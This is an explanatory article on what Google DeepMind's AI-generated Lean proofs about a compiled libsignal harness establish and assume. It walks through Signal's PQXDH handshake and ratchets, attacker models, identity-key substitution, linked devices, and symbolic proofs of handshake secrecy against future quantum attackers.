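# What Google DeepMind's Lean theorems about Signal state and assume

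## What was proved, and the protocol it concerns

Signal is a free messaging app. It encrypts each message on the sender's phone and decrypts it on the recipient's, so the servers handle only ciphertext. The Signal protocol is the set of rules by which two phones agree on keys and keep changing them. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use it. Signal publishes its implementation as an open-source library called libsignal.

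On 10 November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google published computer-checked proofs that a program built from libsignal has several of the security properties that the protocol's designers intended. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), the report on the work, lists four kinds of guarantee. Handshake secrecy means that only the two parties can learn the key their conversation starts with. Authentication means that the other party is who it appears to be. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals keys today cannot use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that messages become safe again some time after a theft, once the two phones have exchanged fresh secrets without interference. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) puts the number of theorems at ten.

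The theorems concern the harness binary, a small command-line program linked with libsignal. They do not cover the Signal app or all of libsignal. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the program handles setting up one-to-one conversations and exchanging messages in them.

*Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (anoni.net, 2026) reports that five people completed the work in four weeks and that AI agents generated all of the proofs, about 6.5 million lines in Lean, a programming language for stating and checking mathematics. The text of DeepMind's announcement, as quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), gives "over six million lines", but the description attached to the web page of Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026)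 gives "over three million". The proofs rest on about 26,000 further lines of definitions and statements, which people have to judge for themselves.

Cohn-Gordon and colleagues formally analysed the design of the Signal protocol in 2016. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) points out that a secure design does not guarantee that a particular program is free of bugs, or that the compiled version preserves the design's protections. For instance, the design may require Alice's phone to check a signature, but a programmer may leave the check out. Every proof about the design remains correct, and nobody notices the missing check because honest messages still go through.

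### One message from Alice to Bob

Alice wants to send Bob the message "Lunch at one?". The two have never written to each other, and Bob's phone is switched off.

Each phone holds an identity key, which consists of a private key that the phone keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. In Signal, the private key is a large number *a*, and the public key is the point *A* = *aG* on a fixed elliptic curve, where *G* is a publicly known starting point. Computing *A* from *a* takes a fraction of a second, but no known method can recover *a* from *A* in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. Two people can use such keys to agree on a secret in public. Alice multiplies Bob's public point *B* by her private number *a* to get *aB*, Bob computes *bA*, and both get the same point, *abG*. An eavesdropper who has seen only *A* and *B* has no practical way to compute it. This is the Diffie–Hellman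 key exchange, one of the primitives, or basic cryptographic functions, from which Signal's designers built the protocol.

The exchange gives the most protection when both sides contribute fresh keys, but Bob's phone is off, so it has uploaded some prekeys to Signal's server in advance. These are public keys whose private halves stay with Bob. One is an elliptic-curve key that his phone replaces from time to time. Others are one-time keys, each meant for a single conversation, and keys for a post-quantum scheme, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Bob's phone signs the replaceable prekey and the post-quantum ones with his identity key so that a dishonest server cannot substitute its own.

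PQXDH is the handshake that turns all this into a shared key. Alice's phone downloads Bob's public identity key and a prekey of each sort, checks the signatures, and makes a fresh key pair for this one occasion. Then it computes the following, where DH is the Diffie–Hellman calculation and the double bar joins values end to end:

```
DH1 = DH(Alice's identity key, Bob's signed prekey)
DH2 = DH(Alice's fresh key,    Bob's identity key)
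DH3 = DH(Alice's fresh key,    Bob's signed prekey)
DH4 = DH(Alice's fresh key,    Bob's one-time prekey)
SS  = a random secret, locked with Bob's post-quantum prekey

SK  = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ DH4 ‖ SS)
```

KDF, a key derivation function, scrambles its inputs into a key that looks random to anyone who lacks even one of those inputs. DH1 ties the result to Alice's identity and DH2 ties it to Bob's. DH3 and DH4 depend only on keys that the phones later delete, so someone who steals both identity keys after that still cannot rebuild SK. If the server has run out of Bob's one-time prekeys, the phones leave out DH4.

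SS is included to protect against quantum computers. A large enough one could recover *a* from *A*, and with it all four Diffie–Hellman values, from traffic recorded years before. Alice's phone produces SS by key encapsulation, which uses Bob's public post-quantum key to generate a random secret and a ciphertext that only Bob's private key can open. The security of this step depends on a different mathematical problem, which nobody knows how to solve quickly with a quantum computer. *PQXDH in Lean*, Braga's separate formalization of the handshake, uses the same parts: Diffie–Hellman, key derivation, key encapsulation, and authenticated encryption, which is a cipher that also detects tampering.

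Alice's phone uses SK as the starting value for two ratchets, which are mechanisms that turn each key into the next and cannot be reversed. It does not encrypt the lunch message with SK itself.

The older one is the Double Ratchet, whose simpler half is a chain of keys. The phone derives a message key and the next chain key from the current chain key, encrypts one message, and deletes the keys it has used. This provides forward secrecy during a conversation, because a thief who copies the phone's keys after the tenth message can compute the key for the eleventh but not for the ninth.

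With a chain alone, the thief could read everything that follows. So whenever the conversation changes direction, the phone about to send makes a new Diffie–Hellman key pair, puts the public key in its message header, and mixes the new shared secret into the keys. Suppose the thief copied everything on Alice's phone just before Bob wrote back. The thief can still read Bob's reply, because its key depends on Bob's new public key, which is sent unencrypted, and on the private key stolen from Alice. But Alice's phone then makes a new pair, and the thief can't read her next message because its key depends on a private key he has never had. This recovery, called post-compromise security, works against a thief who only listens, but one who intercepts the messages and substitutes his own keys can stay in the conversation.

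A quantum computer would undo the recovery too, since it could work out the new private keys from the public ones. Signal therefore runs a post-quantum ratchet, SPQR, beside the Double Ratchet. SPQR brings in fresh secrets by key encapsulation, whose public keys and ciphertexts are each more than a thousand bytes long, compared with 32 bytes for an elliptic-curve key. The phones therefore send them in pieces over many messages, and fresh secrets arrive less often. Part of this code had machine-checked proofs before DeepMind's work. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs for the core of SPQR that are rechecked whenever Signal's engineers change the code. The checks catch, for example, changes that could make the program crash. Cryspen left more ambitious security properties, such as keeping messages secret, for later.

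The Double Ratchet and SPQR together form the Triple Ratchet. Each supplies a key for every message, and a key derivation function combines the two into the key that encrypts it, so an attacker needs both supplied keys to read the message.

Alice's phone encrypts "Lunch at one?" and sends the result to the server, along with her public identity key, the fresh public key, the ciphertext that contains SS, and a note of which prekeys it used. When Bob turns his phone on in the evening, it does the corresponding calculations with the private halves of his prekeys and arrives at the same SK. It then starts the two ratchets, decrypts the message, and deletes the private half of the one-time prekey. When Bob answers, his phone sends a new public key with the reply, and the ratchets continue from there.

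### What a theorem in Lean is

Lean theorems are text, like programs. Here is a small one:

```lean
theorem even_of_four_dvd (n : Nat) (h : 4 ∣ n) : 2 ∣ n :=
  Nat.dvd_trans (by decide) h
```

The first line is the statement that for any natural number *n*, if 4 divides *n*, then 2 divides *n*. The assumption that 4 divides *n* is called *h*. The second line is the proof, which combines *h* with the fact that 2 divides 4. In Lean, a proof of this kind is a function that takes a number and evidence that 4 divides it, and returns evidence that 2 divides it.

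The Lean kernel is the small program that checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is meant to prove. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of Lean's logic, regardless of who wrote it. In DeepMind's system, a team of AI agents searched for proofs. Chaudhuri and colleagues approved a specification, which consists of the formal statement to be proved and the definitions it uses, and counted a proof only once the kernel had checked it against that specification. The agents may make any number of wrong attempts, which the kernel rejects.

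A commenter under Schneier's post asked who was going to read six million lines. Nobody has to read them to check the proof, because Lean's kernel does that. People do have to read the statement that was proved, which for Signal is much longer than one line. The kernel can't check whether that statement is the one anybody wanted, or whether its assumptions hold for a real phone.

Four divides neither 6 nor 7, so the little theorem is true for both numbers but doesn't tell us that 6 is even and 7 is odd. Its proof is a function that needs evidence for *h*, and for these numbers there is none. A proof of "if this, then that" leaves "that" open wherever "this" is false. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. If we assume that 4 divides *n* and that *n* is 7, we can prove that Signal is secure, and the kernel will accept the proof.

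One condition in the Signal theorems works just like *h*. anoni.net notes that the proofs assume Alice and Bob already hold each other's identity keys. In ordinary use, Alice's phone gets Bob's identity key from Signal's server. Someone who controlled the server could send a different key, and her phone would then complete a correct handshake with the wrong person. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, modeled this case in Verifpal, its program for finding attacks on models of protocols. The attacker in the model could replace both parties' long-term identity keys, and all six properties the firm tested, covering the confidentiality and authentication of three messages, failed. This result is consistent with the Lean theorems because their condition is false in this case. To get the guarantees in the theorems, Signal users have to make the condition true by comparing safety numbers,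 short codes computed from the two identity keys, over a channel the attacker does not control.

Messages can still be safe when one of the theorem's conditions is false. For example, the server may have sent the right key all along, even if Alice never compares safety numbers. Her messages are then as safe as anyone's, but she can't conclude that from the theorem.

A Signal theorem states, roughly, that the attacker cannot learn the key if three kinds of assumptions hold: the attacker has only the specified abilities, the cryptographic primitives behave as specified, and the processor carries out the program's instructions as defined.

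The attacker in Chaudhuri and colleagues' model controls the network and the servers, and can steal long-term keys or everything that one party's program has stored. It cannot time the phone's calculations or measure how much power they use, so none of the theorems covers attacks that rely on those measurements.

The agents proved nothing about the code of the cryptographic primitives. Some theorems assume that the primitives are perfect, and others assume that an ordinary computer can break them only with a small probability.

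In the third and most unusual layer, the team compiled libsignal version 0.105.4 with the standard Rust compiler for AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of ARM processors, and reasoned about the resulting machine code. Because the theorems describe the compiled program, they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they do assume that the processor behaves according to its mathematical definition.

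## What the attacker can do, and what counts as security

A theorem about secrecy needs an attacker who is as strong as possible without winning by definition. Someone holding Bob's unlocked phone would be too strong, because he can read Alice's lunch message on the screen and no protocol can stop that. A neighbor on the same Wi-Fi, who sees only ciphertext, would be too weak. The attacker in Chaudhuri and colleagues' theorems runs the network and the servers, and he can steal keys.

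### The network, the servers and the phones

An attacker who runs the network can read, drop, delay, repeat or alter any packet. He can also send messages in anyone's name, including messages that no honest phone would produce. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026), in *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet*, found an attack using such a message on Signal's published description of the Double Ratchet, which gives the decryption routine as Python code. In that code, Bob's phone compares the public key in the message header with the last one it received. If they differ, the phone performs a ratchet step and gets a new chain key. Before the first message arrives, both the last key received and the chain key are None, Python's empty value. If the attacker puts None in the header, the keys match, so the phone skips the ratchet step and computes the message key from None. Anyone can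 compute that key, so the attacker can forge the first message that Bob decrypts. Cheval and colleagues found no program with this flaw, mainly because the handshake normally fills in those values first. Signal has since corrected the description.

An attacker who controls the servers can also choose which prekeys to hand out. Bob's signatures prevent a dishonest server from replacing his signed prekeys, but the server can tell Alice's phone that no one-time prekeys are left. The phones then complete the handshake without DH4, and neither Alice nor Bob notices, but the first message stays vulnerable to key theft for longer. The attacker can also block messages, and Chaudhuri and colleagues do not include delivery in their list of properties.

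The attacker's thefts come in two sizes. He can take a long-term key, meaning the private half of an identity key, or he can take one party's entire state. For the Double Ratchet, Cheval and colleagues list what that state contains:

- the root key, from which the phone derives each new chain
- one chain key for sending and one for receiving
- the private half of the phone's current Diffie–Hellman pair, and the other phone's latest public key
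- the keys of any messages that the phone has skipped because they are late

A phone also stores its identity key, the private halves of its prekeys, and the secrets of SPQR.

Theft here means a copy made at one moment, as when border officers image a phone and hand it back. This excludes spyware that stays on the phone, because it can copy each new key as the phone makes it, so the conversation cannot recover.

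In Cheval and colleagues' model, the attacker can steal single items from the list above, which allows more precise guarantees. An attacker with only Alice's sending chain key can read her next few messages but not Bob's reply, which depends on the root key. A theorem about theft of the entire state also covers this attacker, who knows less than someone who took everything. But it doesn't guarantee the secrecy of Bob's reply, even though the reply is safe in this case.

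### Thefts that a theorem has to exclude

A formal definition of secrecy has to exclude some phone thefts. If the attacker could copy Bob's phone while "Lunch at one?" was still waiting on the server, no protocol could keep the message secret, because the phone has to hold whatever it needs to decrypt it. The fewer thefts the definition excludes, the stronger the theorem. A definition that excluded all thefts would be much easier to satisfy, but a theorem based on it wouldn't show whether any of Alice's messages stay secret after a phone is stolen.

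Cryptographers often write the exclusions as a freshness condition. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Security properties*, part of a separate Lean project on PQXDH, defines secrecy through a game. The attacker may control the network, steal long-term keys, and learn the keys of conversations. He must then tell the key of one test conversation from a random string. Without a further rule, he could always win by learning the test conversation's key, so the freshness condition excludes wins of this sort.

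The exclusions in the DeepMind theorems are part of the Lean specification, so they are among the definitions that people have to judge for themselves. The protocol makes some exclusions unavoidable, because a message cannot stay secret from a thief who finds its key on the phone, or everything needed to compute it.

This includes messages that have been sent but not yet received. Alice's phone deletes the key to the lunch message as soon as it has encrypted it, but Bob's phone is off until the evening, so anyone who copies Bob's phone in the afternoon can read the message.

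An attacker who controls the network can also exploit late messages. If Bob sends two messages and the second arrives first, Alice's phone moves the chain forward two steps, decrypts the second message, and stores the unused key until the first arrives. The attacker can cause this by holding back the message he wants to read and letting the next one through. He then steals the stored key.

A missing one-time prekey also matters if someone later copies Bob's phone. After an ordinary handshake, the phone deletes the private half of the one-time prekey, and nobody can compute DH4 from what remains. If the server claimed to have none left, the remaining inputs to SK depend on Bob's identity key, signed prekey and post-quantum prekey. Bob's phone keeps the signed prekey for a while, since other people may be using it. It may also keep the post-quantum prekey, because Signal has a "last resort"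 version for when the single-use ones run out. If it has kept both, a thief who copies the phone before it replaces and deletes them can rebuild SK and read the first message, even days after Bob read it.

### The four goals

**Handshake secrecy** means that when Alice's and Bob's phones complete a handshake with each other, the attacker does not learn SK. He would need every input, and for each Diffie–Hellman value he needs one of two private keys:

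| Input | Private keys that are enough to compute it |
|---|---|
| DH1 | Alice's identity key, or Bob's signed prekey |
| DH2 | Alice's fresh key, or Bob's identity key |
| DH3 | Alice's fresh key, or Bob's signed prekey |
| DH4 | Alice's fresh key, or Bob's one-time prekey |

An attacker who steals both identity keys after the handshake can compute DH1 and DH2 but not DH3, so he doesn't learn SK. But if he has Bob's identity key before the handshake, he can sign his own prekeys, have the server send them to Alice's phone, and impersonate Bob. *From Specs to Apps* (Said, Morio and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the handshake's guarantees depend on which keys the attacker has and when he gets them.

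**Authentication** is usually defined to mean that if Bob's phone accepts a conversation as Alice's, then Alice's phone started one with Bob and both phones have the same key. This fails if the attacker has Alice's identity key, since he can then do anything her phone can do. It also fails if he has stolen Bob's signed prekey, even if he has stolen nothing from Alice. He chooses the fresh key himself, which lets him compute DH2, DH3 and DH4, and he computes DH1 from the stolen prekey and Alice's public identity key. Bob's phone then accepts his message as Alice's.

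Other analyses also find a weakness in the first message. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) covers X3DH, the handshake that PQXDH replaced, followed by the Double Ratchet. One of the six properties, the authentication of Alice's first message, failed even when the attacker could not replace anyone's identity key. The firm says this is inherent in letting Alice write while Bob is offline, and that Bob can fully authenticate her only after he has replied and the ratchet has made a full round trip. This result need not contradict a theorem that the handshake authenticates the parties, but the two may define authentication differently, so their definitions should be compared.

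**Forward secrecy** means that if both phones have used and deleted a message's key, a later theft does not reveal it. This holds even if the attacker has recorded every packet since the conversation began and interfered freely. The phones must have deleted the key and anything from which it could be computed, which programs can fail to do. Besides the flaw in the published description, Cheval and colleagues confirmed two attacks on forward secrecy in Signal's main implementation, which its developers then fixed. The three researchers knew of no earlier report of a weakness in Signal's forward secrecy.

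**Post-compromise security** means that after a theft, later messages become secret again. According to anoni.net, this holds in the DeepMind theorems only if the attacker does not actively interfere at the next key update.

Researchers have used the name for two properties. In the version that Cheval and colleagues prove, the attacker has to stay passive for just one step between the theft and the message in question, and may interfere before and after that step. In the weaker version, he may only listen throughout the interval. Some earlier computer-aided analyses proved only the weaker version, which is simpler to model. To model it, the researcher gives the attacker an old state of Alice's phone after the phone has moved on, and asks whether he can work out the current key. Real phones no longer have their old states, but an attacker who receives one late is in the same position as one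 who stole it at the time and then only listened.

### Six messages and a theft

How soon a conversation recovers depends on when the phones make their fresh keys. In Cheval and colleagues' description, a phone does this on receiving a new public key, before its owner has typed anything. Suppose Bob's new public key *Y* reaches Alice's phone, whose current private key is *x*. The phone then does the following:

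```
RK', receiving chain = KDF(RK,  DH(x,  Y))
make a fresh private key x'
RK'', sending chain  = KDF(RK', DH(x', Y))
```

RK is the root key. The phone deletes each root key once it has used it, so it keeps only RK''.

Alice and Bob now exchange six messages, each arriving before the next is sent. After the third, an attacker copies everything on Alice's phone, and from then on he only listens.

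| | Message | Can the thief read it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: "Lunch at one?" | No | Both phones have deleted the key |
| 2 | Bob: "Sure. Where?" | No | Both phones have deleted the key |
| 3 | Alice: "The noodle place." | No | Both phones have deleted the key, and the stolen chain key leads only forward |
| | *Theft of Alice's entire state* | | |
| 4 | Alice: "Bring cash." | Yes | Its key is the next one on the stolen chain |
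| 5 | Bob: "Will do." | Yes | Its key depends on Alice's stolen private key and on a public key in the header |
| 6 | Alice: "See you there." | No | Its key depends on a private key that Alice's phone made after the theft |

Forward secrecy covers messages 1 to 3, and post-compromise security covers message 6. No goal covers messages 4 and 5. They come after the theft, so forward secrecy doesn't apply, and before any secret that the thief lacks, so post-compromise security doesn't apply yet. During this gap, the thief can read and forge messages. With the stolen chain key, he could send Bob "Make it two o'clock" in Alice's name.

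The gap is longer if the thief copies Alice's phone just after message 5 arrives, because the phone has already made the private key for message 6 and he gets that too. He can then read message 6 and Bob's next reply, and Alice's phone recovers only when that reply arrives. The thief could also have read more by copying Bob's phone at the time of the original theft. It had already made the key pair for message 5, and message 6 depends on the same pair, so he could have read messages 4, 5 and 6.

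Security requires that the thief only read messages, not interfere with them. Suppose he intercepts message 5, replaces Bob's new public key with one of his own, and re-encrypts "Will do." to match. He can do this because he has Alice's root key and her private key. Her phone accepts the message, makes a fresh private key, and combines it with the thief's public key to produce a secret that he can also compute. He decrypts message 6, re-encrypts it under keys that Bob's phone will accept, and passes it on. From then on he can read every message, but he has to decrypt and re-encrypt each one because the two phones no longer share any keys.

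Under the definition that Cheval and colleagues use, a message can stay secret despite some interference. If the thief forges "Make it two o'clock" but lets the new public keys in messages 5 and 6 through unchanged, message 6 is still secret. Under the weaker definition, that one forgery is enough to remove any guarantee about message 6.

SPQR does not change the results in the table for a thief with an ordinary computer. He needs the keys from both ratchets to read a message, so recovery in the Double Ratchet is enough to stop him. Cheval and colleagues modeled SPQR as completely insecure and found that the other guarantees still held.

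The table follows one session, which is the set of keys that grows out of a single handshake. A conversation can involve several sessions. Signal's session manager, Sesame, creates, selects and deletes them, for instance after a decryption error, and a phone tries an incoming message against each session it has. The stolen state included Alice's identity key, which no ratchet replaces. After message 6, the thief can still use it to start a new session with Bob as Alice. The old session has recovered, but Bob may now be talking to the thief in the same chat window. Said and colleagues modeled Signal and WhatsApp Web and, in both, reproduced a known counterexample to post-compromise security for the whole conversation. They say some stronger forms of the property fail because of the way Sesame manages sessions. If someone has copied Alice's phone, she needs a new identity key, because exchanging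 a few more messages doesn't stop the thief from starting new sessions with the old one.

### Whose identity key it is

All of this assumes that each phone has the other's true identity key, *A* or *B*, from the start. Suppose the server gives Alice's phone a key *E* that the attacker made, along with prekeys he signed with it. The signatures are valid, so her phone completes the handshake with him, and he completes another with Bob while posing as Alice. He decrypts each message with one set of keys and re-encrypts it with the other.

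The ratchets don't help here because each phone exchanges its fresh secrets directly with the attacker, so every update gives him the next key. After a theft, by contrast, fresh secrets shut the thief out because he lacks the new private keys.

Symbolic Software ran its model with and without this assumption, which isolates its effect. In both runs, the messages and calculations were the same, and the attacker received both parties' long-term private keys at the end.

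| | Identity keys authentic | Attacker can replace identity keys |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of messages 1, 2 and 3 | All three hold | All three fail |
| Authentication of message 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Authentication of messages 2 and 3 | Both hold | Both fail |

Cheval and colleagues make the same assumption as the DeepMind team. In their description of the protocol, participants authenticate identity keys "out of band", meaning by some route other than the protocol itself.

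Signal users can check each other's identity keys by comparing safety numbers. The app turns the two identity keys into 60 digits and a QR code. If an attacker sits in the middle, Alice's app computes its number from her key *A* and the attacker's key *E*, while Bob's app computes a different number from his key *B* and whatever key the attacker showed him. If Alice and Bob meet and scan each other's codes, they will see that the numbers don't match. Reading the digits aloud on a call also works if they know each other's voices and the attacker can't fake them. Sending the digits in the chat doesn't work, because the attacker can change them.

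A safety number comparison remains valid until either person's identity key changes. It also covers earlier messages if neither key has changed since the conversation began. When Bob reinstalls Signal on a new phone without transferring his old data, he gets a new identity key, and Alice's app shows a notice that the safety number has changed. Alice would see the same notice if an attacker substituted a different key for Bob's, and she can distinguish the two cases only by comparing safety numbers again.

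Many people never compare safety numbers. In August 2026 Signal added an automatic check of identity keys, according to a Russian news report on the proofs, *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026). If the check works as intended, it makes the theorems' assumption true for more people. The DeepMind team did not assess how the check works in the finished app, so evidence that it works as intended has to come from elsewhere.

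Safety numbers don't help against a stolen identity key. The thief in the six-message example uses Alice's real key when he starts his new session with Bob, so Alice's and Bob's numbers will still match.

### One device each

anoni.net reports that the theorems about the compiled program apply only when Alice and Bob each use a single device. Many Signal users also link a laptop or a tablet to their account. The protocol runs between pairs of devices, and each pair has at least one session of its own. If Bob has a phone and a laptop, Alice's phone encrypts "Lunch at one?" separately for each.

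Suppose a thief copies the data on Bob's laptop, and Bob then leaves the laptop unused. Alice and Bob's phones keep exchanging fresh secrets, so the session between them is safe. The session between Alice's phone and the laptop gets no fresh secrets from the laptop, so the thief can keep reading the message copies that Alice's phone encrypts for it. Bob sees no sign of this in the messages on his phone.

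Security also depends on whether every device linked to Bob's account is his. An attacker who links a device to the account receives a copy of each new message encrypted for that device, so he can read it without breaking the encryption. Antipov mentions reports of attackers doing this. Linked devices share the account's identity key, so the safety number doesn't change when someone adds one. Bob can check the list of linked devices in Signal's settings for any he doesn't recognize.

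### Earlier definitions of Signal's security

Cryptographers had to decide what Signal should guarantee before anyone could prove it, partly because its designers had published the protocol without formally defining its goals. In a 2017 conference paper, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues treated the handshake and the Double Ratchet as a branching series of stages, each of which produces a key. The attacker controls the network, picks one stage, and wins if he can tell its key from a random string. He can steal long-term keys and session states, and learn the random numbers a phone used to make its fresh keys. A freshness condition specifies which combinations of thefts would make the test trivial.

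In *The Double Ratchet* (2019), Alwen, Coretti and Dodis left out the handshake and assumed that Alice and Bob start with a shared secret. Their definition therefore has no identity keys, and an attacker cannot impersonate Bob at the start. It is more demanding in other ways. A phone must be able to decrypt each message immediately, even if earlier ones never arrive. The attacker can copy either party's state repeatedly and can even choose the random numbers that a phone uses. But he may not forge messages between copying a state and the recovery, and the definition limits how many turns the recovery may take.

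The attackers in both older analyses can exploit bad randomness, which makes them stronger in this respect than the attacker that anoni.net describes, who steals long-term keys and states. According to the same account, Chaudhuri and colleagues did not verify the code that generates keys. A phone with a faulty random number generator might never recover from the theft of its keys and state, because the thief could guess each "fresh" key. But the DeepMind theorems cover the handshake, which Alwen and colleagues left out, and the post-quantum parts, which Signal added after both older analyses.

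Antipov reports that the DeepMind team also found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, though none was a flaw in Signal's code. Mathematicians and their reviewers can miss a case in a long proof on paper. Cheval and colleagues add that such proofs often simplify the protocol, for instance by leaving out the stored keys for late messages, which a thief who copies the phone also gets.

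Computer-aided analyses have also had limits. Cheval and colleagues describe one that covered at most three ratchet steps and another whose attacker could steal only Diffie–Hellman private keys. Their own analysis of the Double Ratchet alone covers any number of steps and lets the attacker steal any value in the state. When they added PQXDH before the Double Ratchet, they could prove recovery only for a single session and with restrictions on what the attacker may steal.

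## The theorems that assume perfect cryptography

A protocol can leak a message even when nobody can break its encryption. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao gave a simple example in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). Alice encrypts a message with Bob's public key and attaches her name. Bob decrypts it and, to confirm that it arrived, sends it back encrypted with the public key of whoever's name is on it. An attacker intercepts Alice's ciphertext, replaces her name with his own, and forwards it. Bob then sends the message back encrypted with the attacker's public key, so the attacker can read it.

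Dolev and Yao studied flaws like this one by assuming that the encryption was perfect. Someone with the right key can decrypt a message, and someone without it learns nothing, however lucky they are or however much computing power they have. Researchers call this the symbolic model because it represents messages as symbolic expressions rather than strings of bits. Some of DeepMind's theorems about Signal use this model.

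### What an attacker can derive

In the symbolic model, every message is a term. The simplest terms are names, which stand for keys and other random values, and larger terms combine smaller ones. A toy version in Lean needs only three kinds of term:

```lean
inductive Term
  | name : Nat → Term            -- a key or other random value
  | pair : Term → Term → Term    -- two terms side by side
  | enc  : Term → Term → Term    -- enc m k is m encrypted with key k

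inductive Derives (S : Term → Prop) : Term → Prop
  | known   : S t → Derives S t
  | join    : Derives S a → Derives S b → Derives S (.pair a b)
  | first   : Derives S (.pair a b) → Derives S a
  | second  : Derives S (.pair a b) → Derives S b
  | encrypt : Derives S m → Derives S k → Derives S (.enc m k)
  | decrypt : Derives S (.enc m k) → Derives S k → Derives S m
```

The second definition lists everything the attacker can do with *S*, the set of terms he has seen. He can join two terms into a pair or split a pair into its two terms. He can encrypt a term he has with a key he has, and he can decrypt a ciphertext if he has its key.

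Suppose the attacker has seen only `enc m k`, where *m* and *k* are two different names. Only the decryption rule could give him *m*, and it requires *k*. He can pair the ciphertext with itself, or encrypt it using itself as the key, and repeat these steps indefinitely.

The proof that none of this gives him *m* uses the collection *C* of all terms he can build from the ciphertext by joining and encrypting. If he takes apart a pair in *C* or decrypts a ciphertext he made himself, he just gets back terms he already had. Only the original ciphertext has contents that would be new to him, but he needs *k* to open it, and he cannot build *k* because it is a bare name. So he never gets a term outside *C*, and *m* is outside it. If he later steals *k*, one use of the decryption rule gives him *m*.

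A term is secret in this sense if the attacker cannot derive it. This definition suits random keys better than ordinary text. The attacker can write "Lunch at one?" without having seen Alice's ciphertext, so that message never counts as secret. SK, the key Signal's handshake produces, doesn't have this problem because it depends on random values.

### From one ciphertext to a conversation

A model of Signal also has to represent exchanges of messages, programs that store information, and thefts. *LeanDY* (Jeanteur, Solitro and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean library for this kind of proof, separate from DeepMind's work. The library keeps a trace, a list of everything the participants and the attacker have done. One kind of entry records a message on the network, which the attacker then knows, and another records that the attacker has compromised a participant.

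Each term in LeanDY also has a label. The attacker may know terms labeled public but never gets those labeled secret. A term private to Bob becomes public if the attacker compromises Bob. Honest participants may put a term on the network only if its label is public, so a program that sent a secret key unencrypted would fail the check.

A conversation can have any number of messages, so nobody can check every possible trace separately. Jeanteur and colleagues instead prove an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step by an honest participant or the attacker preserves. The invariant therefore holds in every trace, however long. The argument about *C* worked the same way.

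Some other tools search for attacks. Verifpal, the program that Symbolic Software used on Signal, replaces values in a protocol with values the attacker knows, and checks after each combination of replacements whether the attacker can derive a secret or forge a message. The number of combinations grows so fast that the search on the Signal model never finished until the firm changed the program. A successful search produces an actual attack, but a failed invariant proof is harder to interpret, because the protocol may be secure and the invariant badly chosen.

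The automated analysis by Cheval and colleagues covers any number of steps of the Double Ratchet, although Jeanteur and colleagues consider fully automated tools a poor fit for complex protocols with an unlimited number of rounds. So the difficulty of automating the analysis depends a good deal on the protocol and how researchers model it.

### Handshake secrecy

EconoTimes describes one of the symbolic results, a proof that the handshake stays secret from a future quantum attacker. It says the guarantees about messages, including forward secrecy and post-compromise security, come from theorems in the computational model, where messages are strings of bits and the attacker is a computer with limited time.

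A symbolic theorem about handshake secrecy has roughly the following shape. The names are illustrative and do not come from DeepMind's files.

```lean
theorem handshake_secrecy
    (run   : PossibleRun trace)
    (ids   : IdentityKeysAuthentic trace alice bob)
    (done  : HandshakeCompleted trace alice bob SK)
    (fresh : NoExcludedTheft trace alice bob) :
    ¬ Derives (seen trace) SK
```

The four lines in parentheses are assumptions. The first allows any run in which the honest phones follow their program and the attacker does anything within his powers. The second is that Alice and Bob have each other's true identity keys, and the third is that their phones have completed a handshake with each other and obtained SK. The fourth excludes thefts that would reveal SK under any protocol. The last line is the conclusion that the attacker cannot derive SK, even using everything he has seen.

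None of the four lines mentions perfect cryptography. That assumption is in the definition of `Derives`, which has no rule for decrypting a ciphertext without its key. Someone who checked only the list of assumptions would miss it, along with any other power that the definition leaves out.

For PQXDH, `Derives` needs more rules than in the toy version, because the handshake also uses signatures, key derivation, key encapsulation and Diffie–Hellman. Diffie–Hellman also requires an equation. Alice computes *aB* and Bob computes *bA*, and the model has to treat the two as the same term for the phones to agree on a key.

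### A quantum computer as a rule

EconoTimes and anoni.net report the quantum result without giving the rule behind it. Researchers usually model a quantum computer by adding one line to the attacker's abilities:

```lean
  | quantum : Derives S (.ecPublic a) → Derives S a
```

This rule lets anyone who has an elliptic-curve public key derive the private key. The model does not represent qubits or running time. It has no such rule for post-quantum keys, because they are designed to resist quantum computers.

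Suppose the attacker recorded Alice's handshake with Bob. He has both public identity keys, Bob's public prekeys, Alice's fresh public key, and the ciphertext that contains the post-quantum secret SS. He then derives what he can:

1. He applies the quantum rule to each elliptic-curve key and gets all the private halves.
2. He uses them to compute DH1, DH2, DH3 and DH4.
3. He needs SS to compute SK, and only Bob's post-quantum private key opens the ciphertext that contains it. The quantum rule doesn't apply to that key, so he cannot go on.

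The theorem would be false for the older X3DH handshake, which had no SS, because the same attacker would have SK after the second step.

The word "future" is an important restriction, because the handshake can protect Alice only against an attacker who gets a quantum computer after it is over. An attacker who had one during the handshake could compute Bob's private identity key from his public one, then use it to sign their own prekeys and impersonate Bob, just as if they had stolen the key. Signal's PQXDH specification acknowledges that authentication still relies on elliptic curves.

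### Traffic recorded today

Suppose Alice writes to Bob about the result of a genetic test, which will be as sensitive in 2045 as it is in 2026. Someone with access to an internet provider's network stores the encrypted traffic. He can't read it, but storage is cheap, so he keeps it until 2045, when he gets access to a large quantum computer.

He computes all four Diffie–Hellman values from the recorded public keys, but according to the theorem he still cannot derive SK. Without SK he has no starting value for the ratchets, and so no message keys. This conclusion about message keys depends on how the ratchets work as well as on handshake secrecy.

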